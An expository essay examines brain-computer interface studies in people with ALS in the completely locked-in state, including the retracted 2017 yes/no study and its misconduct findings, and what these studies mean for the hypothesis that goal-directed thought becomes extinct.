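Okahara, Takano and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months. None had used a brain-computer interface before. The device used a light flickering more than 30 times a second, which produces electrical activity at a matching rate in the visual cortex, at the back of the head. This activity grows when the person attends to the light. In each trial, the experimenter asked the patient to attend to the light or ignore it for 30 seconds. An instruction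 to attend counted as followed if the activity stayed above a set threshold for four seconds, and an instruction to ignore if it never did.

The median accuracy across the three patients was 83.3%, but this figure combines tasks of different difficulty. Two men who could still move their eyes chose among several lights and averaged 81.3% and 92.5%, where guessing would have scored 25% and 33%. The third patient, a 37-year-old woman, had a single light, so guessing would have scored 50%. She lost all movement six weeks after the study began, and two doctors independently diagnosed CLIS. She averaged 78.9% over the full 27 months.

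She got about 189 of 240 trials right, and guessing would almost never produce more than 145. She does not seem to have used leftover eye movement. The light was about 15 degrees to one side of her line of sight, and electrodes around her eyes picked up less than 3 microvolts. A movement of one degree would have produced about 20 microvolts. She was attending to the light without looking at it, so a person with paralysed eyes can still direct their attention on request.

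Her control was unsteady. She scored above chance in 27 of 40 sessions, but each session had only six trials, so a single good or bad day means little. Her answers to her family's yes-or-no questions did not seem reliable enough, and the team sometimes asked for several responses before accepting a choice. She chose a Father's Day present this way, giving nine consistent responses for a gift box of beer. Guessing would produce any particular set of nine responses once in 512 attempts on average. The choice is still weaker evidence than the 240 trials, because nobody could check whether it was the present she wanted. She died of a sudden heart arrhythmia nine days after last using the device successfully.

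Okahara and colleagues point out that she differed from the seven people in the 2008 analysis in several ways. None of those seven had used a flickering-light device, which may demand less attention than the older systems because the light produces most of the brain response by itself. Her carers had also kept her eyes healthy by giving her drops and closing her eyes when she was not using them, and the team taped them open for each session. The man with the 112 electrodes had lost his corneas and could not have used this device.

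These differences make it hard to attribute her success to the early training. She trained for six weeks before CLIS, with one to four sessions a month, and completed perhaps a few dozen trials. To find out whether the training protected her, researchers would have to give the same device to someone with equally healthy eyes who was already in CLIS. If that person also succeeded, the early start would have been unnecessary.

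The small amount of practice is another difficulty for the idea that the BCI preserved her goal-directed thought. Her 240 scored trials of 30 seconds each total two hours over more than two years. Calibration and her family's questions added somewhat more. If she also tried to answer or ask for something 20 times a day with no result, only about 1% of her attempts had any effect. Under the simple learning rule, the strength of a response settles near its average reward, so hers should have fallen almost to nothing. But her accuracy increased over the first six months, most of which she spent in CLIS.

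A defender of the hypothesis could reply that animals learn the conditions under which a response is rewarded. A rat that gets food only while a lamp is on will keep pressing a lever during those periods and stop at other times. Similarly, the patient might have kept the habit of attending to a light during sessions while her other goals faded. This would save the hypothesis, but early training would then have preserved only one skill in one setting, not her planning and wanting in general.

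Her case doesn't meet Silvoni and colleagues' condition for refutation, because she first used the device before she entered CLIS and the device depends only loosely on operant learning. A man who had electrodes implanted in his brain after he entered CLIS later came closer to meeting the condition. But the woman understood spoken instructions and chose to follow them month after month, long after her last movement, so complete paralysis had not extinguished her goal-directed thought.

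### The seven-year implant user

In *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024) followed a woman for more than seven years. If constant practice prevents the extinction of goal-directed thought, it should have worked best for her. Surgeons placed electrode strips on the surface of her brain in October 2015, when she was 58. When she tried to move her right hand, the device turned the resulting change in her motor cortex into a click, which she could use to choose letters or call a carer.

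At first the patient used the implant only outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. She relied on it more as her eye movements weakened, and from the autumn of 2019 she no longer used the tracker. A night setting was added in September 2020, and for the next 11 months the implant was on for 20 to 24 hours a day. She mostly used it to call a carer, who then asked closed questions that she answered with a small movement at the corner of her mouth. Without the implant she could not start a conversation. Probably few people as paralysed as she was have had their thoughts lead to a useful result so often.

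Nearly six years after the operation, her clicks became unreliable, and her carers were increasingly unsure whether her calls were deliberate. She stopped using the implant at night in October 2022 and altogether by March 2023. She could still move the corner of her mouth then, but the movement had become hard to interpret. She lost that movement over the following months and entered CLIS.

The order of events counts against extinction as the cause. Her control began to fade while the device still responded to her attempts and she could still make a voluntary movement, so her thoughts still had effects. Discouragement could not have started the problem, but it might have made it worse later, as the clicks became unreliable and fewer of her attempts would have succeeded.

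Vansteensel and colleagues could also rule out a broken implant. In regular tests, they asked the woman to try to tap her fingers, and separately stroked her hand with a brush. By the beginning of the eighth year, the electrodes no longer picked up any consistent difference between trying to move and resting, but they still clearly registered her brain's response to the brush. Either her brain no longer produced a usable signal when she tried to move her hand, or she was no longer able to try consistently.

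Brain scans suggest why. Between 2015 and 2023, brain tissue fell from 82% to 58% of the measured volume of her right frontal lobe, with fluid replacing the lost tissue. Across the whole right hemisphere, the tissue share fell by 13 percentage points, compared with about three in healthy ageing. Vansteensel and colleagues think ALS had probably destroyed nerve cells the implant depended on, but they also mention failing attention and cognitive decline as possible causes. She had shown no sign of cognitive impairment in formal tests in 2015 and August 2020, and the team does not report a later test.

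Brain tissue in her right occipital lobe, which contains the visual cortex, fell only from 90% to 88%. Okahara and colleagues recorded from this region. An interface using a flickering light might therefore have kept working for this woman after her motor signals were lost, if she could still see the light and concentrate on it, but nobody tried this.

Her case mainly shows that early training, which is claimed to prevent extinction, cannot guarantee communication in CLIS. She had practised successfully for years, but the signal was still lost once the disease reached the tissue that produced it. The implant could then no longer help to show whether the practice had kept her thinking. The same spread of disease may also explain some of the break that Kübler and Birbaumer found. People who lose their last movement often have the most advanced ALS, so their motor cortex and eye muscles may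 fail at about the same time without one failure causing the other.

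## The retracted study of yes-and-no answers

Most of the devices that failed in CLIS required patients to control a brain signal or concentrate on one stimulus among several. Birbaumer's group then tried to avoid that effort, because they expected classical conditioning to survive complete paralysis. Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017) reported in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* that four people with ALS had answered spoken questions just by thinking "yes" or "no". PLOS Biology retracted the paper in December 2019, after two investigations found scientific misconduct.

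### Four patients and their answers

Two of the patients were in CLIS, and the other two were entering it and could no longer signal reliably. Patient F had been in CLIS for more than four years. Patient W, who was 23, had gone from diagnosis to CLIS in two years.

The researchers used near-infrared spectroscopy to measure blood oxygen at 20 points, or channels, over the front and centre of the head. Patients heard statements such as "Your husband's name is Joachim" and thought "ja" or "nein" in the pause that followed. Each session had 20 statements, half of them true. Software learned from the training sessions to tell the two kinds of answer apart. In later sessions it classified each answer immediately and gave the patient the result.

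Patients F, G and B also heard open questions, whose answers only they knew. ICT&health's *Completely Locked-in People able to Communicate via Brain-Computer Interface* (2017) gives "Are you happy?" as an example. All three repeatedly answered "yes" to questions about their quality of life. The researchers did not ask W open questions because they thought W's emotional state was too difficult. Birbaumer told PLOS he hoped that more patients would now "decide for life" when they needed a ventilator.

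These answers are weak evidence for that claim. Chaudhary and colleagues considered an answer sufficiently certain if the patient gave it seven times out of ten over a long period. Random answers would meet that standard on about a third of questions, since either "yes" or "no" could come up that often by chance. Software with a slight bias towards "yes" would also make any patient seem content.

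### The reported accuracy

For the live sessions, the paper reported average accuracies of 78.6% for F, 78.8% for G, 75.8% for B and 70% for W, counting only the days on which each patient scored above chance. By the paper's count, this left out 220 of the 560 questions in these sessions, including half of G's.

An average of this kind would be high even if the answers were random. In a session of 20 questions, guessing reaches 70% about 6% of the time, and the average score in those sessions is about 72%. The stronger part of the claim was therefore that the patients scored above chance on 10 of 14 days of live sessions, far more often than they would have by guessing.

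The training results give another reason for doubt. The researchers also ran their software on EEG and on electrical signals from around the eyes. The eye signals gave above-chance results on 25 of 49 training days, and EEG did on 19. Signals with no information should do so on two or three. Chaudhary and colleagues called the successes with eye signals rare. Perhaps some patients were still making tiny eye movements that matched their answers, in which case they were not completely locked in. Otherwise, the method was probably finding patterns in noise.

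### Whether the result would have refuted the hypothesis

When the paper came out, Birbaumer said, "The striking results overturn my own theory," meaning his theory that people in CLIS cannot communicate (Dworetzky, 2017, *Brain-computer interface lets deeply paralyzed people communicate thoughts*).

Chaudhary and colleagues argued that thinking "yes" to a familiar fact is automatic, like nodding in a conversation, and takes no act of will. They therefore did not count their four patients as refuting the extinction hypothesis, since refuting it requires operant learning.

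This defence works better for "Berlin is the capital of France", which a person can answer from what they learned at school, than for "Are you happy?". To answer the second, a person has to consider how things are going now, and their answer may be different next month. Reliable answers to such questions would have been some evidence that patients still cared how their lives went.

### Spüler's reanalysis

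Martin Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher in informatics at Tübingen, tried to reproduce the results from the recordings that the group had put online. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019), he identified an error in how the group had compared "yes" with "no".

The comparison used a *t* test, which asks whether a difference is large relative to how much it varies. In its simplest form,

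$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where *d̄* is the average difference between "yes" and "no", *s* is how much that difference varies between measurements, and *n* is the number of independent measurements. A large *t* means that luck is an unlikely explanation.

For each channel, the group had averaged the trials within each session and then averaged across sessions. This left one "yes" curve and one "no" curve per channel, and the test treated the 20 channels as 20 independent measurements. But the channels sit close together on one head and mostly rise and fall together, which made *s* very small and *t* very large.

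The group needed to know whether the difference between "yes" and "no" recurred from session to session, but averaging the sessions first had removed that information. Similarly, someone who finds that 20 thermometers in one garden all read higher on Wednesday than on Tuesday can be sure that this Wednesday was warmer, but has learned almost nothing about whether Wednesdays usually are. Adding thermometers would not help, because the question requires readings from more weeks.

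Spüler checked this by shuffling the labels, so that each trial counted as "yes" or "no" at random. This removed any real difference between the two groups of trials, so a sound test would have produced a significant result in about one shuffle in 20. The group's method produced one in all ten shuffles that Spüler tried.

He then averaged over the channels before testing whether the difference held up across sessions. It did not for any of the four patients. Because averaging can hide an effect confined to one part of the brain, he also analysed each channel separately, and again found no significant difference.

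Finally, Spüler trained similar software on nine-tenths of each day's trials and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every trial had been tested. Average accuracy was 49.4%, and it was not significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

The reanalysis is very strong evidence against the group's *t* test, because the shuffled labels show the error directly. It is weaker evidence about the software. The paper left out some settings, so Spüler could not repeat the procedure exactly, and he could not explain how the group had obtained more than 70% in live sessions.

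### The group's reply

PLOS Biology published a reply alongside the critique in April 2019. The two main researchers wrote it with Sudhir Pathak of the University of Pittsburgh, who had not been an author of the original paper. In *Response to: "Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state"*, Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019) objected that they had never averaged the channels together, because each one measures a different region of the brain. That was true, but Spüler had criticized them for treating the channels as independent. Their reply did not explain the shuffled labels.

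Their second and better argument was that the software should be trained only on sessions in which the patient was alert, and that Spüler had mixed the sessions at random. People in CLIS doze during the day, and software trained on both alert and sleepy sessions may learn nothing useful.

A rule like this is reasonable if researchers set it in advance and apply it without looking at the scores. But the 2017 paper stated that the analysis left out no sessions. The EEG results also only partly supported such a rule. In three patients, accuracy was somewhat worse when there was more of the slow activity associated with drowsiness, but in F, who had been in CLIS longest, accuracy was better when there was more of it.

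The reply also corrected an omission. The group had uploaded only 28 of F's 58 sessions, and now added the rest.

PLOS Biology had also commissioned an outside view, Scherer's *Thought-based interaction* (2019). Scherer thought that different software settings were probably a main reason for the conflicting results, and blamed the dispute on missing detail. He recommended training software on earlier sessions and testing it on later ones, as in real use. He also warned that with ten trials of each kind, accuracies below 80% are likely to be due to chance, whereas the group had used a threshold of 70%.

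### Missing records and discarded data

Spüler had taken his concerns to the University of Tübingen in the spring of 2018. *Untersuchungskommission stellt wissenschaftliches Fehlverhalten durch Tübinger Hirnforscher fest* (2019), the university's June press release, reports that its investigators found the researchers had left out some of their data without clear criteria, partly because of technical problems and partly on the senior professor's personal decision. The researchers had also not published their analysis script, and the data they handed over did not reproduce the published results.

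For every patient, the number of days with data differed from the number in the paper. The paper gave results for 12 days for one patient and 14 for another, but the commission had data for only 8 and 12. The commission also learned that a former member of Birbaumer's staff had warned him in November 2015, more than a year before publication, that a correct analysis gave no significant results. It concluded that this information pointed to falsification of data.

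The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, ran its own investigation and heard both researchers. Two more people came forward in April 2019 to confirm and extend the allegations. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the researchers had not filmed their examinations in full, although they claimed in the paper that they had. They had analysed some patients' data only in summary form, and had left out much data from all the patients without making this clear. The DFG also found a misrepresentation in the 2019 reply.

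In Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in "Brain Reading" Research*, Birbaumer said that carers often had to interrupt the filming, for example to suction saliva from a patient's mouth, and that the group had therefore not uploaded data it could not analyse. He accepted that he had been unable to refute the allegations but stood by the studies.

Interruptions could plausibly explain the gaps in the filming, but not the results for days without data. Discarding bad sessions may not account for all the live scores either, since guessing would produce ten scores of at least 70% only in roughly 170 sessions of 20 questions. The university's commission could not check how the software had produced those scores, because the researchers did not disclose essential parts of it.

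### Sanctions, retraction and settlement

In September 2019 the DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants or reviewing for it for five years, and Chaudhary for three. It asked both to retract the two papers and demanded that Birbaumer repay some of the money. The University of Tübingen had opened disciplinary proceedings against Birbaumer. It said in its *Statement der Universität Tübingen zur Entscheidung der DFG vom 19. September 2019* (2019) that his senior professorship would end that month and that it would refuse any request to renew it.

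PLOS Biology's editors retracted the study and the reply on 16 December 2019 because both institutions had found misconduct, according to the notice, *Retraction* (2019). The authors declined to sign the notice and stood by their data, analyses and conclusions.

Birbaumer sued the DFG in 2020, and they settled in 2022. DFG (2022) reports that they agreed the investigation had followed the foundation's rules and that the sanctions would end on 1 January 2023, more than a year and a half early. The court made no final finding on the misconduct, and each side kept its own view of it. Shortly before the settlement, Birbaumer told a reporter "We won the case" and said the retraction would have to be lifted. The DFG rejected this account, and the agreed text does not mention lifting the retraction. MDedge reported that Chaudhary had also sued, but the settlement covers only Birbaumer.

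Neither institution ruled on whether people in CLIS can communicate. Their findings were about how the researchers had handled and reported their data.

The 2017 paper reported that all four families were still using the system and felt great relief. If the answers were noise, relatives may have been acting on wishes the patients never expressed. The Tübingen commission asked for a contact point for patients and their families, and the university's rector said that advising them was the most urgent task.

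### What is left for the extinction hypothesis

The study cannot count against the hypothesis, because its data are unreliable. Spüler's 49.4% should not be counted as four more failures in CLIS either, which would slightly favour the hypothesis, because the records are incomplete and the researchers had already chosen what to keep.

The task may also have been impossible. Chaudhary and colleagues had no physiological explanation for why "yes" and "no" should change blood oxygen differently. They also cited a similar test in which EEG had not reliably separated the two answers in 14 healthy people. If silent answers cannot be told apart from outside the skull, someone with a clear mind would fail as often as someone with no intentions. In the formula applied to the Lyon results, *f* would then be 0.95, and a failed test would leave the doctor's estimate at 50%.

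The retraction weakens a related claim, that automatic answers offer a way around the loss of operant learning. Spüler pointed out that the group's earlier success with near-infrared light, reported in 2014, used the same approach on patient F and is therefore open to the same doubts.

He also suggested a different explanation for the failures in CLIS. All four patients had unusually slow dominant brain rhythms, between 6.25 and 8 cycles per second, which could mean impaired thinking or consciousness. The group replied that slowing has many possible causes, including ventilation that bypasses the nose, and that it is dangerous to declare patients unconscious on this basis. Slow rhythms alone cannot show whether these patients were impaired, but they make it unsafe to assume that every patient in these trials had an intact mind.

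### Other attempts at yes-or-no communication

The best-known attempts by other groups used EEG, so they do not replicate the near-infrared result. Christoph Guger and colleagues reported in 2017 that people in CLIS had answered questions by attending to vibrations on the skin. Spüler found that their claim rested on ten trials per test and that the accuracies were not significantly above chance. In 2019 Chang-Hee Han and colleagues reported live communication through EEG with one patient in CLIS. The result still needs to be repeated in other people.

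Spüler concluded that there was no sound evidence of communication in CLIS, but he did not discuss the woman whom Okahara and colleagues had followed as she progressed into CLIS. Her 240 trials are much better evidence that a person in CLIS can follow instructions, although her answers to her family's questions were unreliable. None of this independently confirms that people in CLIS can reliably answer yes-or-no questions through near-infrared light or EEG.

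In 2022, some of the retracted paper's authors wrote in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that, to their knowledge, it was not known whether communication through brain signals remained possible in CLIS. By then, they had implanted electrodes in a patient's brain.

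## The man who spelled with electrodes in his brain

The man who received the electrodes was born in 1985 and had ALS. He lost his speech and his ability to walk within months of his diagnosis in August 2015, and he went on a ventilator in July 2016. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* reports that, after entering CLIS, he used the implant to write about his care, his meals and his four-year-old son. This case bears more directly on the extinction hypothesis than any other, because he learned to control the implant only after losing his last means of communication.

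### The last eye signals

Before the implant, the man typed with an eye tracker for a year, until he could no longer hold his gaze still. His family then spelled with him from a board of coloured letters, treating any visible eye movement as "yes" and none as "no". He expected to lose this method too and asked for another, so his family contacted Birbaumer and Chaudhary. From March 2018, electrodes around his eyes picked up movements that his relatives could no longer see reliably, and he used them to choose letters that a computer read aloud. He was one of four people in the 2020 study by Tonin and colleagues.

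The eye signal kept shrinking. In February 2019 it fell below 20 microvolts, and he communicated with it for the last time. He had already used his eyes to consent to brain surgery. A family judge reviewed the consent, visited him and approved the operation.

In March 2019 surgeons placed two arrays in the left side of his brain, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long. One went into the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, and the other two centimetres away into the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. A brain scan before the operation had shown no shrinkage or other sign of degeneration.

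### Eighty-six days of failure

The day after the operation, the team asked him questions with known answers and told him to reply with his eyes, as he had before. The firing of his brain cells did not differ between "yes" and "no". His attempts to move his hand, tongue or feet, or to imagine moving them, also produced no consistent response. Several electrodes registered a change whenever someone else moved his fingers, thumb or wrist, which showed that the electrodes were working.

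On day 86 the team gave up looking for the signal of an intended movement and tried neurofeedback. They turned the firing of a few cells into a tone and asked the man to change it, which he did on his first attempt. He first matched the tone to a target on day 98, and by day 106 he was choosing letters and spelling freely.

If the team had stopped on day 85, his case would have counted as another failure in CLIS and seemed to support the extinction claim. His goals can hardly have returned overnight, so the change of method must explain most of the difference. The same could be true of some of the seven people whose failures Kübler and Birbaumer reported in 2008.

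It is unclear why trying to move his hand produced no usable signal. The team suggests that ALS may have affected the cells, or that the cells had gone too long without movement or sensation. The second explanation resembles extinction on a small scale, since a command to a hand that never moves might well fade. But if that happened, what he lost was a motor command, and he still had wishes about how his hand should lie. The woman who used an implant for seven years also lost the signal of attempted movement, but her frontal lobe had shrunk badly by then, whereas his scan was normal.

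### Turning firing into a tone

The software counted how often the cells near a chosen electrode had fired over the previous second, and placed that rate on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single electrode, the calculation is

$$x = \frac{r - a}{b - a}, \qquad f = 120 + 360x$$

where *r* is the firing rate, *a* and *b* are the bottom and top of the range set for that electrode, and *f* is the pitch of the tone in hertz. Suppose the range is 10 to 30 spikes a second. If the cells fire 25 times in a second, *x* is 0.75 and the man hears a tone of 390 hertz. If they slow to 15, the tone drops to 210. The computer updated the tone every quarter of a second, so he heard the effect of whatever he was doing almost at once.

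When the team used more than one electrode, the software averaged their values of *x*, first reversing the scale for any electrode whose cells slowed down when the others sped up. The team never used more than four electrodes for spelling, and the useful ones were in the supplementary motor area.

Each day began with ten minutes of rest while the team measured the cells' normal firing. Training blocks followed, typically of 20 trials each. In each trial the man heard a high or low target tone, in an unpredictable order, and tried to match its pitch with his own tone. In later blocks he also heard a short reward sound when he succeeded. Holding his tone near the top of the range meant "yes", and holding it near the bottom meant "no".

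Nobody has reported what he thought about to move the tone. Silvoni and colleagues say he may have imagined moving his eyes. In older neurofeedback experiments, healthy people described using different strategies, including sensations, feelings and imagined actions, so success does not depend on one particular thought.

### Choosing a letter

Once the man had matched about 80% of the targets in a block, the team usually let him spell. A synthetic voice read out five groups of letters, each named after a colour. To choose a B, which was in the yellow group with E, A, D, C and F, he had to do the following:

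1. When the voice offered "yellow", he raised the tone and held it high for about half a second.
2. He raised it again to confirm the group.
3. As the voice read out E, A, D and C, he lowered the tone to reject each one.
4. At B he raised the tone, and then raised it once more to confirm.

One letter could therefore take eight correct responses. If each response is right 86.6% of the time, his average in the training blocks before spelling, all eight will be right on about a third of attempts (0.866⁸ ≈ 0.32). The confirmation step could catch a mistaken "yes", and the speller had a delete option, but a small drop in his control was still enough to turn a message into nonsense.

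The team held sessions on 135 days, usually three or four days in a row about every two weeks. During the first months of the COVID pandemic, they ran the software remotely while his wife connected the equipment. On 28 of the 135 days he did not control the tone well enough to try spelling. He tried on the other 107 and produced intelligible text on 44 of them.

On each of those 44 days he spelled an average of 131 characters in about two hours, or just over one a minute. His instruction for the night, "Kein shirt aber socken" (no shirt but socks), has 22 characters including spaces and would have taken about 20 minutes at that speed.

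### Comparing his control with guessing

The 86.6% figure comes from the 5,700 trials shortly before spelling, in which he matched the target 4,936 times. It overstates his overall accuracy because the team usually went on to spelling only after a good block, so it leaves out many of his bad blocks.

It is fairer to ask how often guessing would produce blocks as good as his. The probability of getting at least 18 of 20 trials right by guessing is

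$$P(X \ge 18) = \frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} = \frac{211}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0002$$

or about once in 5,000 blocks. The team ran 1,176 blocks in all, so someone who guessed throughout would most likely never have reached 18. The man reached it at least once on 52.6% of the days, or about 71 of 135.

The result is similar under the 80% standard. Guessing would produce 16 or more correct trials in about 0.6% of blocks, or about seven of the 1,176. He scored that well in at least 230. Selecting the best sessions cannot explain a gap of this size. The team also chose the electrodes and their settings from one block and tested them on the next, so fitting the software to noise could not explain the scores either.

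### What he wrote

Many of the messages are requests about his body. He asked for his head to be "always straight", for a head massage from his mother, and for more gel on his eyes. On the third day of spelling he mentioned a bedsore and asked his carer to move his arms. He also wanted goulash soup, and on four days he asked for a beer, which his carers had to give him through his feeding tube.

On the second day of free spelling he thanked Birbaumer and his team, whom he had met more than a year earlier. On day 245 he asked for an album by the rock band Tool to be played loud. On day 462 he wrote that he wanted to "come with you for barbecue" on a family outing the next day. To write that, he had to remember what his family had planned, know when it would happen and want to be there.

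In other messages he looked further ahead. He told his carers to raise the head of his bed whenever visitors came, and he asked his son whether he wanted to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He also wanted the speller to let him "save edit and delete whole phrases", and he wrote this in English because some of the researchers were not native German speakers. He had noticed a problem with the device, thought of a solution and chosen a language to suit his readers, which is goal-directed thought by any ordinary standard.

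Silvoni and colleagues go further and infer from the messages that particular parts of his brain were largely intact, including the language areas and the structures that support memory. The messages show that he could understand instructions, remember events and put sentences together. But people can often do these things despite some brain damage, so the messages are weak evidence that particular areas were intact, and the 2022 paper reports no formal test of his thinking. The messages also come only from his good days, and nobody knows what he was thinking on the 63 days when he tried to spell and produced nothing readable.

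### Whether something else produced the messages

The target tone might have driven the brain cells directly. Cells in this part of the brain can respond to sound, and the team acknowledges that sounds may have contributed to the changes in firing. The target played for a second just before each response. If a high tone made the chosen cells fire faster, the software would have recorded a correct answer even if the man had done nothing. The team increased this risk by choosing electrodes based on cells whose firing differed between high and low targets. The training scores are therefore weaker evidence of intention than the comparison with guessing suggests.

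In free spelling, the man has no target to copy. The voice says "yellow" the same way whether he wants a B or a letter from another group. If the sound alone drove his cells, their activity would tend to select the same options every time. He can spell "Gulaschsuppe" only if his response to "yellow" changes with the letter he is trying to write.

Random firing would not explain the messages either. If the speller's 30 options were equally likely, a particular six-letter word such as "socken" would come up about once in 729 million attempts. The speller could also offer whole words, which makes an accidental word more likely, but an accidental sentence that fits the man's situation would still be very unlikely.

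Good training scores predicted intelligible spelling only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation could be this low even if both tasks rely on the same skill, because the team mostly let him spell after scores of 80% or more, and a correlation is usually low when one measure covers such a narrow range. Spelling was also harder, since he had to keep his place in a word for many minutes.

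The count of 44 intelligible days depends on the raters. Three of the paper's authors judged the output, and the family or the experimenters agreed on what misspelled phrases meant. They all knew what the man was likely to want, which makes it easier to read "kop?f immerlqz gerad" as "head always straight". The message of thanks appears in two versions, with "birbaumer" in the 2022 paper and the nickname "birbäumchen" in the article by Silvoni and colleagues. Outside raters who saw his output mixed with random strings might well have counted fewer than 44 days. But a request for goulash soup followed by pea soup is recognisable without inside knowledge. On his first three days with the speller, he also correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's, which the team could check against a known answer.

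Chaudhary and Birbaumer ran many of the sessions. PLOS Biology had retracted their 2017 study, which is a good reason to want an independent check, and the 2022 study made one much easier. The software automatically saved the firing rates, settings and exact code for each session, and the firing rates and event logs are public. The team states that it lost the data from two sessions during a transfer and left them out. Still, these records cover only one man, and another group would need to repeat the result with another patient.

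He may not have been completely paralysed. Eye recordings made after he had lost the use of the eye-controlled speller still differed slightly between "yes" and "no" when the team later averaged them over tens of trials. He also lost the ability to open his eyes as his disease progressed, though the paper gives no date. The team concedes that a more sensitive measurement might have found some voluntary movement, in which case the diagnosis of CLIS would have been wrong.

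Such a movement could not have produced the messages, because he controlled the speller through nerve cell firing recorded by the electrodes in his brain, not through his eyes. The movement also matters less to the extinction hypothesis than to the diagnosis. His carers could not read his eyes after February 2019, so a twitch too small to see got him nothing he wanted. A defender of the hypothesis could still argue that he felt his eyes move, and that this sensation was an effect that sustained his intentions. That is possible, but the same might be true of anyone in CLIS, which would make the hypothesis very hard to apply.

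### How far the case refutes the hypothesis

The man's earlier experience is the main reason to doubt that he meets the refutation condition, which allows no history of controlling the same BCI before CLIS. He had already used the speller's coloured letter groups with his eyes, so he knew where each letter was. Otherwise he would have had to learn the groups and the tone at the same time, and might have taken much longer or failed.

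Silvoni and colleagues argue that the neurofeedback task was nevertheless new to him. He had never controlled the firing of his brain cells, and the feedback came every quarter of a second, whereas the eye-controlled system had taken three to ten seconds. This argument is convincing because he could not have learned to move the tone from knowing the letter groups, and his old way of answering had failed the day after the operation. Even if he imagined eye movements, he had to discover that this now worked.

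A stricter condition that ruled out anyone who had ever spelled with a device would exclude nearly everyone, since people with ALS who want an implant are likely to have tried everything else first. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell has used his speech implant daily for two years, but his case doesn't test the claim because he can still move slightly.

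If the diagnosis of CLIS was right, the man's case refutes both the claim that complete paralysis by itself prevents operant learning and the claim that everyone in CLIS stops having goals.

His case doesn't rule out a slower kind of extinction, because he had been in CLIS for only about four months when he learned to control the tone. If extinction takes only days, nothing should have been left by then. But if a response takes a year to fall to 0.6% of its original strength, then under the simple learning rule about 18% remains after four months, and a device that responded at once might revive it. After three years, almost nothing would remain.

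His later messages cannot settle this. He wrote the last one about 16 months after he stopped communicating with his eyes, but by then his thoughts had been having effects for a year, at least on days when the team visited. Giving someone a first implant after several years in CLIS would be a much better test.

### The reformulated hypothesis

In 2024 Silvoni and colleagues, including Birbaumer, concluded that the extinction hypothesis needs reformulating. They no longer think that the length of the paralysis and the lack of reward are necessarily the only causes of extinction. Their new version includes physiological factors, such as a decline in the brain's ability to form new connections, and psychosocial factors, which concern the patient's relationships and care.

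They give several reasons why this man may have succeeded. His brain showed no visible damage, he had been in CLIS for only a short time, he knew the speller, and he had clearly wanted the operation. The implant also gave a better signal than electrodes on the scalp. They add that he probably had good support from his family, carers and researchers, though they say nobody had explicitly reported this. People in difficult circumstances may also pay more attention to good news than to bad, which could have helped him keep trying.

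The researchers also revise the theory behind the hypothesis. If a man who cannot move can still link a new response to its effect by ear, then ideas of action do not depend on muscles alone. They propose calling the theory "ideosensorimotor", because hearing and touch can supply the effects that movement used to supply. This is a substantial concession, because the original argument was that CLIS breaks the link between response and effect, and the man's case shows that sound from a loudspeaker can restore it.

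The psychosocial cause fits less well with the original account. A devoted family can read to a man in CLIS, play him music and keep him comfortable, but without a working device they do not know what he wants, so his thoughts still have no consequences. If their company keeps him thinking, it must do so in another way, perhaps by giving him things to think about. That is a reasonable idea, but it is a different theory, in which isolation causes the damage and lost consequences may matter very little.

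A hypothesis with two causes can be tested if both can be measured. Researchers can study smoking and asbestos as separate causes of lung cancer because they can measure people's exposure to each. Silvoni and colleagues do not say how to measure the psychosocial cause, and they say examining it is outside the scope of their article. Until someone measures it, the hypothesis can accommodate almost any result. Good care could explain why one patient learns to spell after five years in CLIS, and poor care or a lost capacity to learn could explain why another fails after five months.

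Their view of how researchers should behave creates a similar problem. They write that communication through a BCI is "unthinkable" unless the researchers become trusted friends of the family, and that a neutral, scientific attitude is counterproductive. This makes some practical sense, since a tired and frightened person will probably work harder for people they like. But if a sceptical team tried the same implant and failed, a defender could always reply that the team had been too distant, so independent replications would count only if they succeeded.

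Researchers could avoid this by recording a patient's time in CLIS, brain scan and weekly hours of company before the first session, along with the result they expect. The reformulated hypothesis might predict, for example, that among people with healthy scans and at least three years in CLIS, those with daily company will learn to control the tone and those without it will not. Several failures in the first group or successes in the second would count heavily against the hypothesis. But few people in CLIS have implants, so such a comparison would take many years. It would be easier with a device that needs no surgery.

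### Neurofeedback in intensive care

Jan Claassen, a neurologist at Columbia University, and colleagues have now tried neurofeedback without surgery on a much larger group of unresponsive people. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes intensive care patients with recent brain injuries who did not respond to their doctors' requests but controlled a beeping tone through ordinary EEG electrodes.

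The patients heard the beeps through headphones. A recorded voice asked them to change how quickly the beeps came by trying to open and close their hands. As they tried, a computer analysed their EEG and adjusted the beeping. The voice encouraged them when the beeping changed and congratulated them when they reached the target. As in the German man's training, the patients heard the effect of their efforts almost at once.

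*Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (Lenz, 2026) reports that 13 of the 41 patients controlled the tone. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) adds that the 13 included everyone in whom a separate examination had found cognitive motor dissociation, a condition in which people try to follow instructions but their bodies do not respond. That agreement makes it less likely that the successes were noise. These 13 patients were also more likely to recover consciousness and independence later.

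The result adds to the evidence that someone can show no outward response and still learn from the effects of their own brain activity. It provides little evidence about extinction, because Claassen's team tested the patients only a few days after they entered hospital, when some goals could remain even under a fast version of the hypothesis. Their unresponsiveness also had a different cause, an injury that had disrupted the brain, and some of the 28 who failed may have been unconscious.

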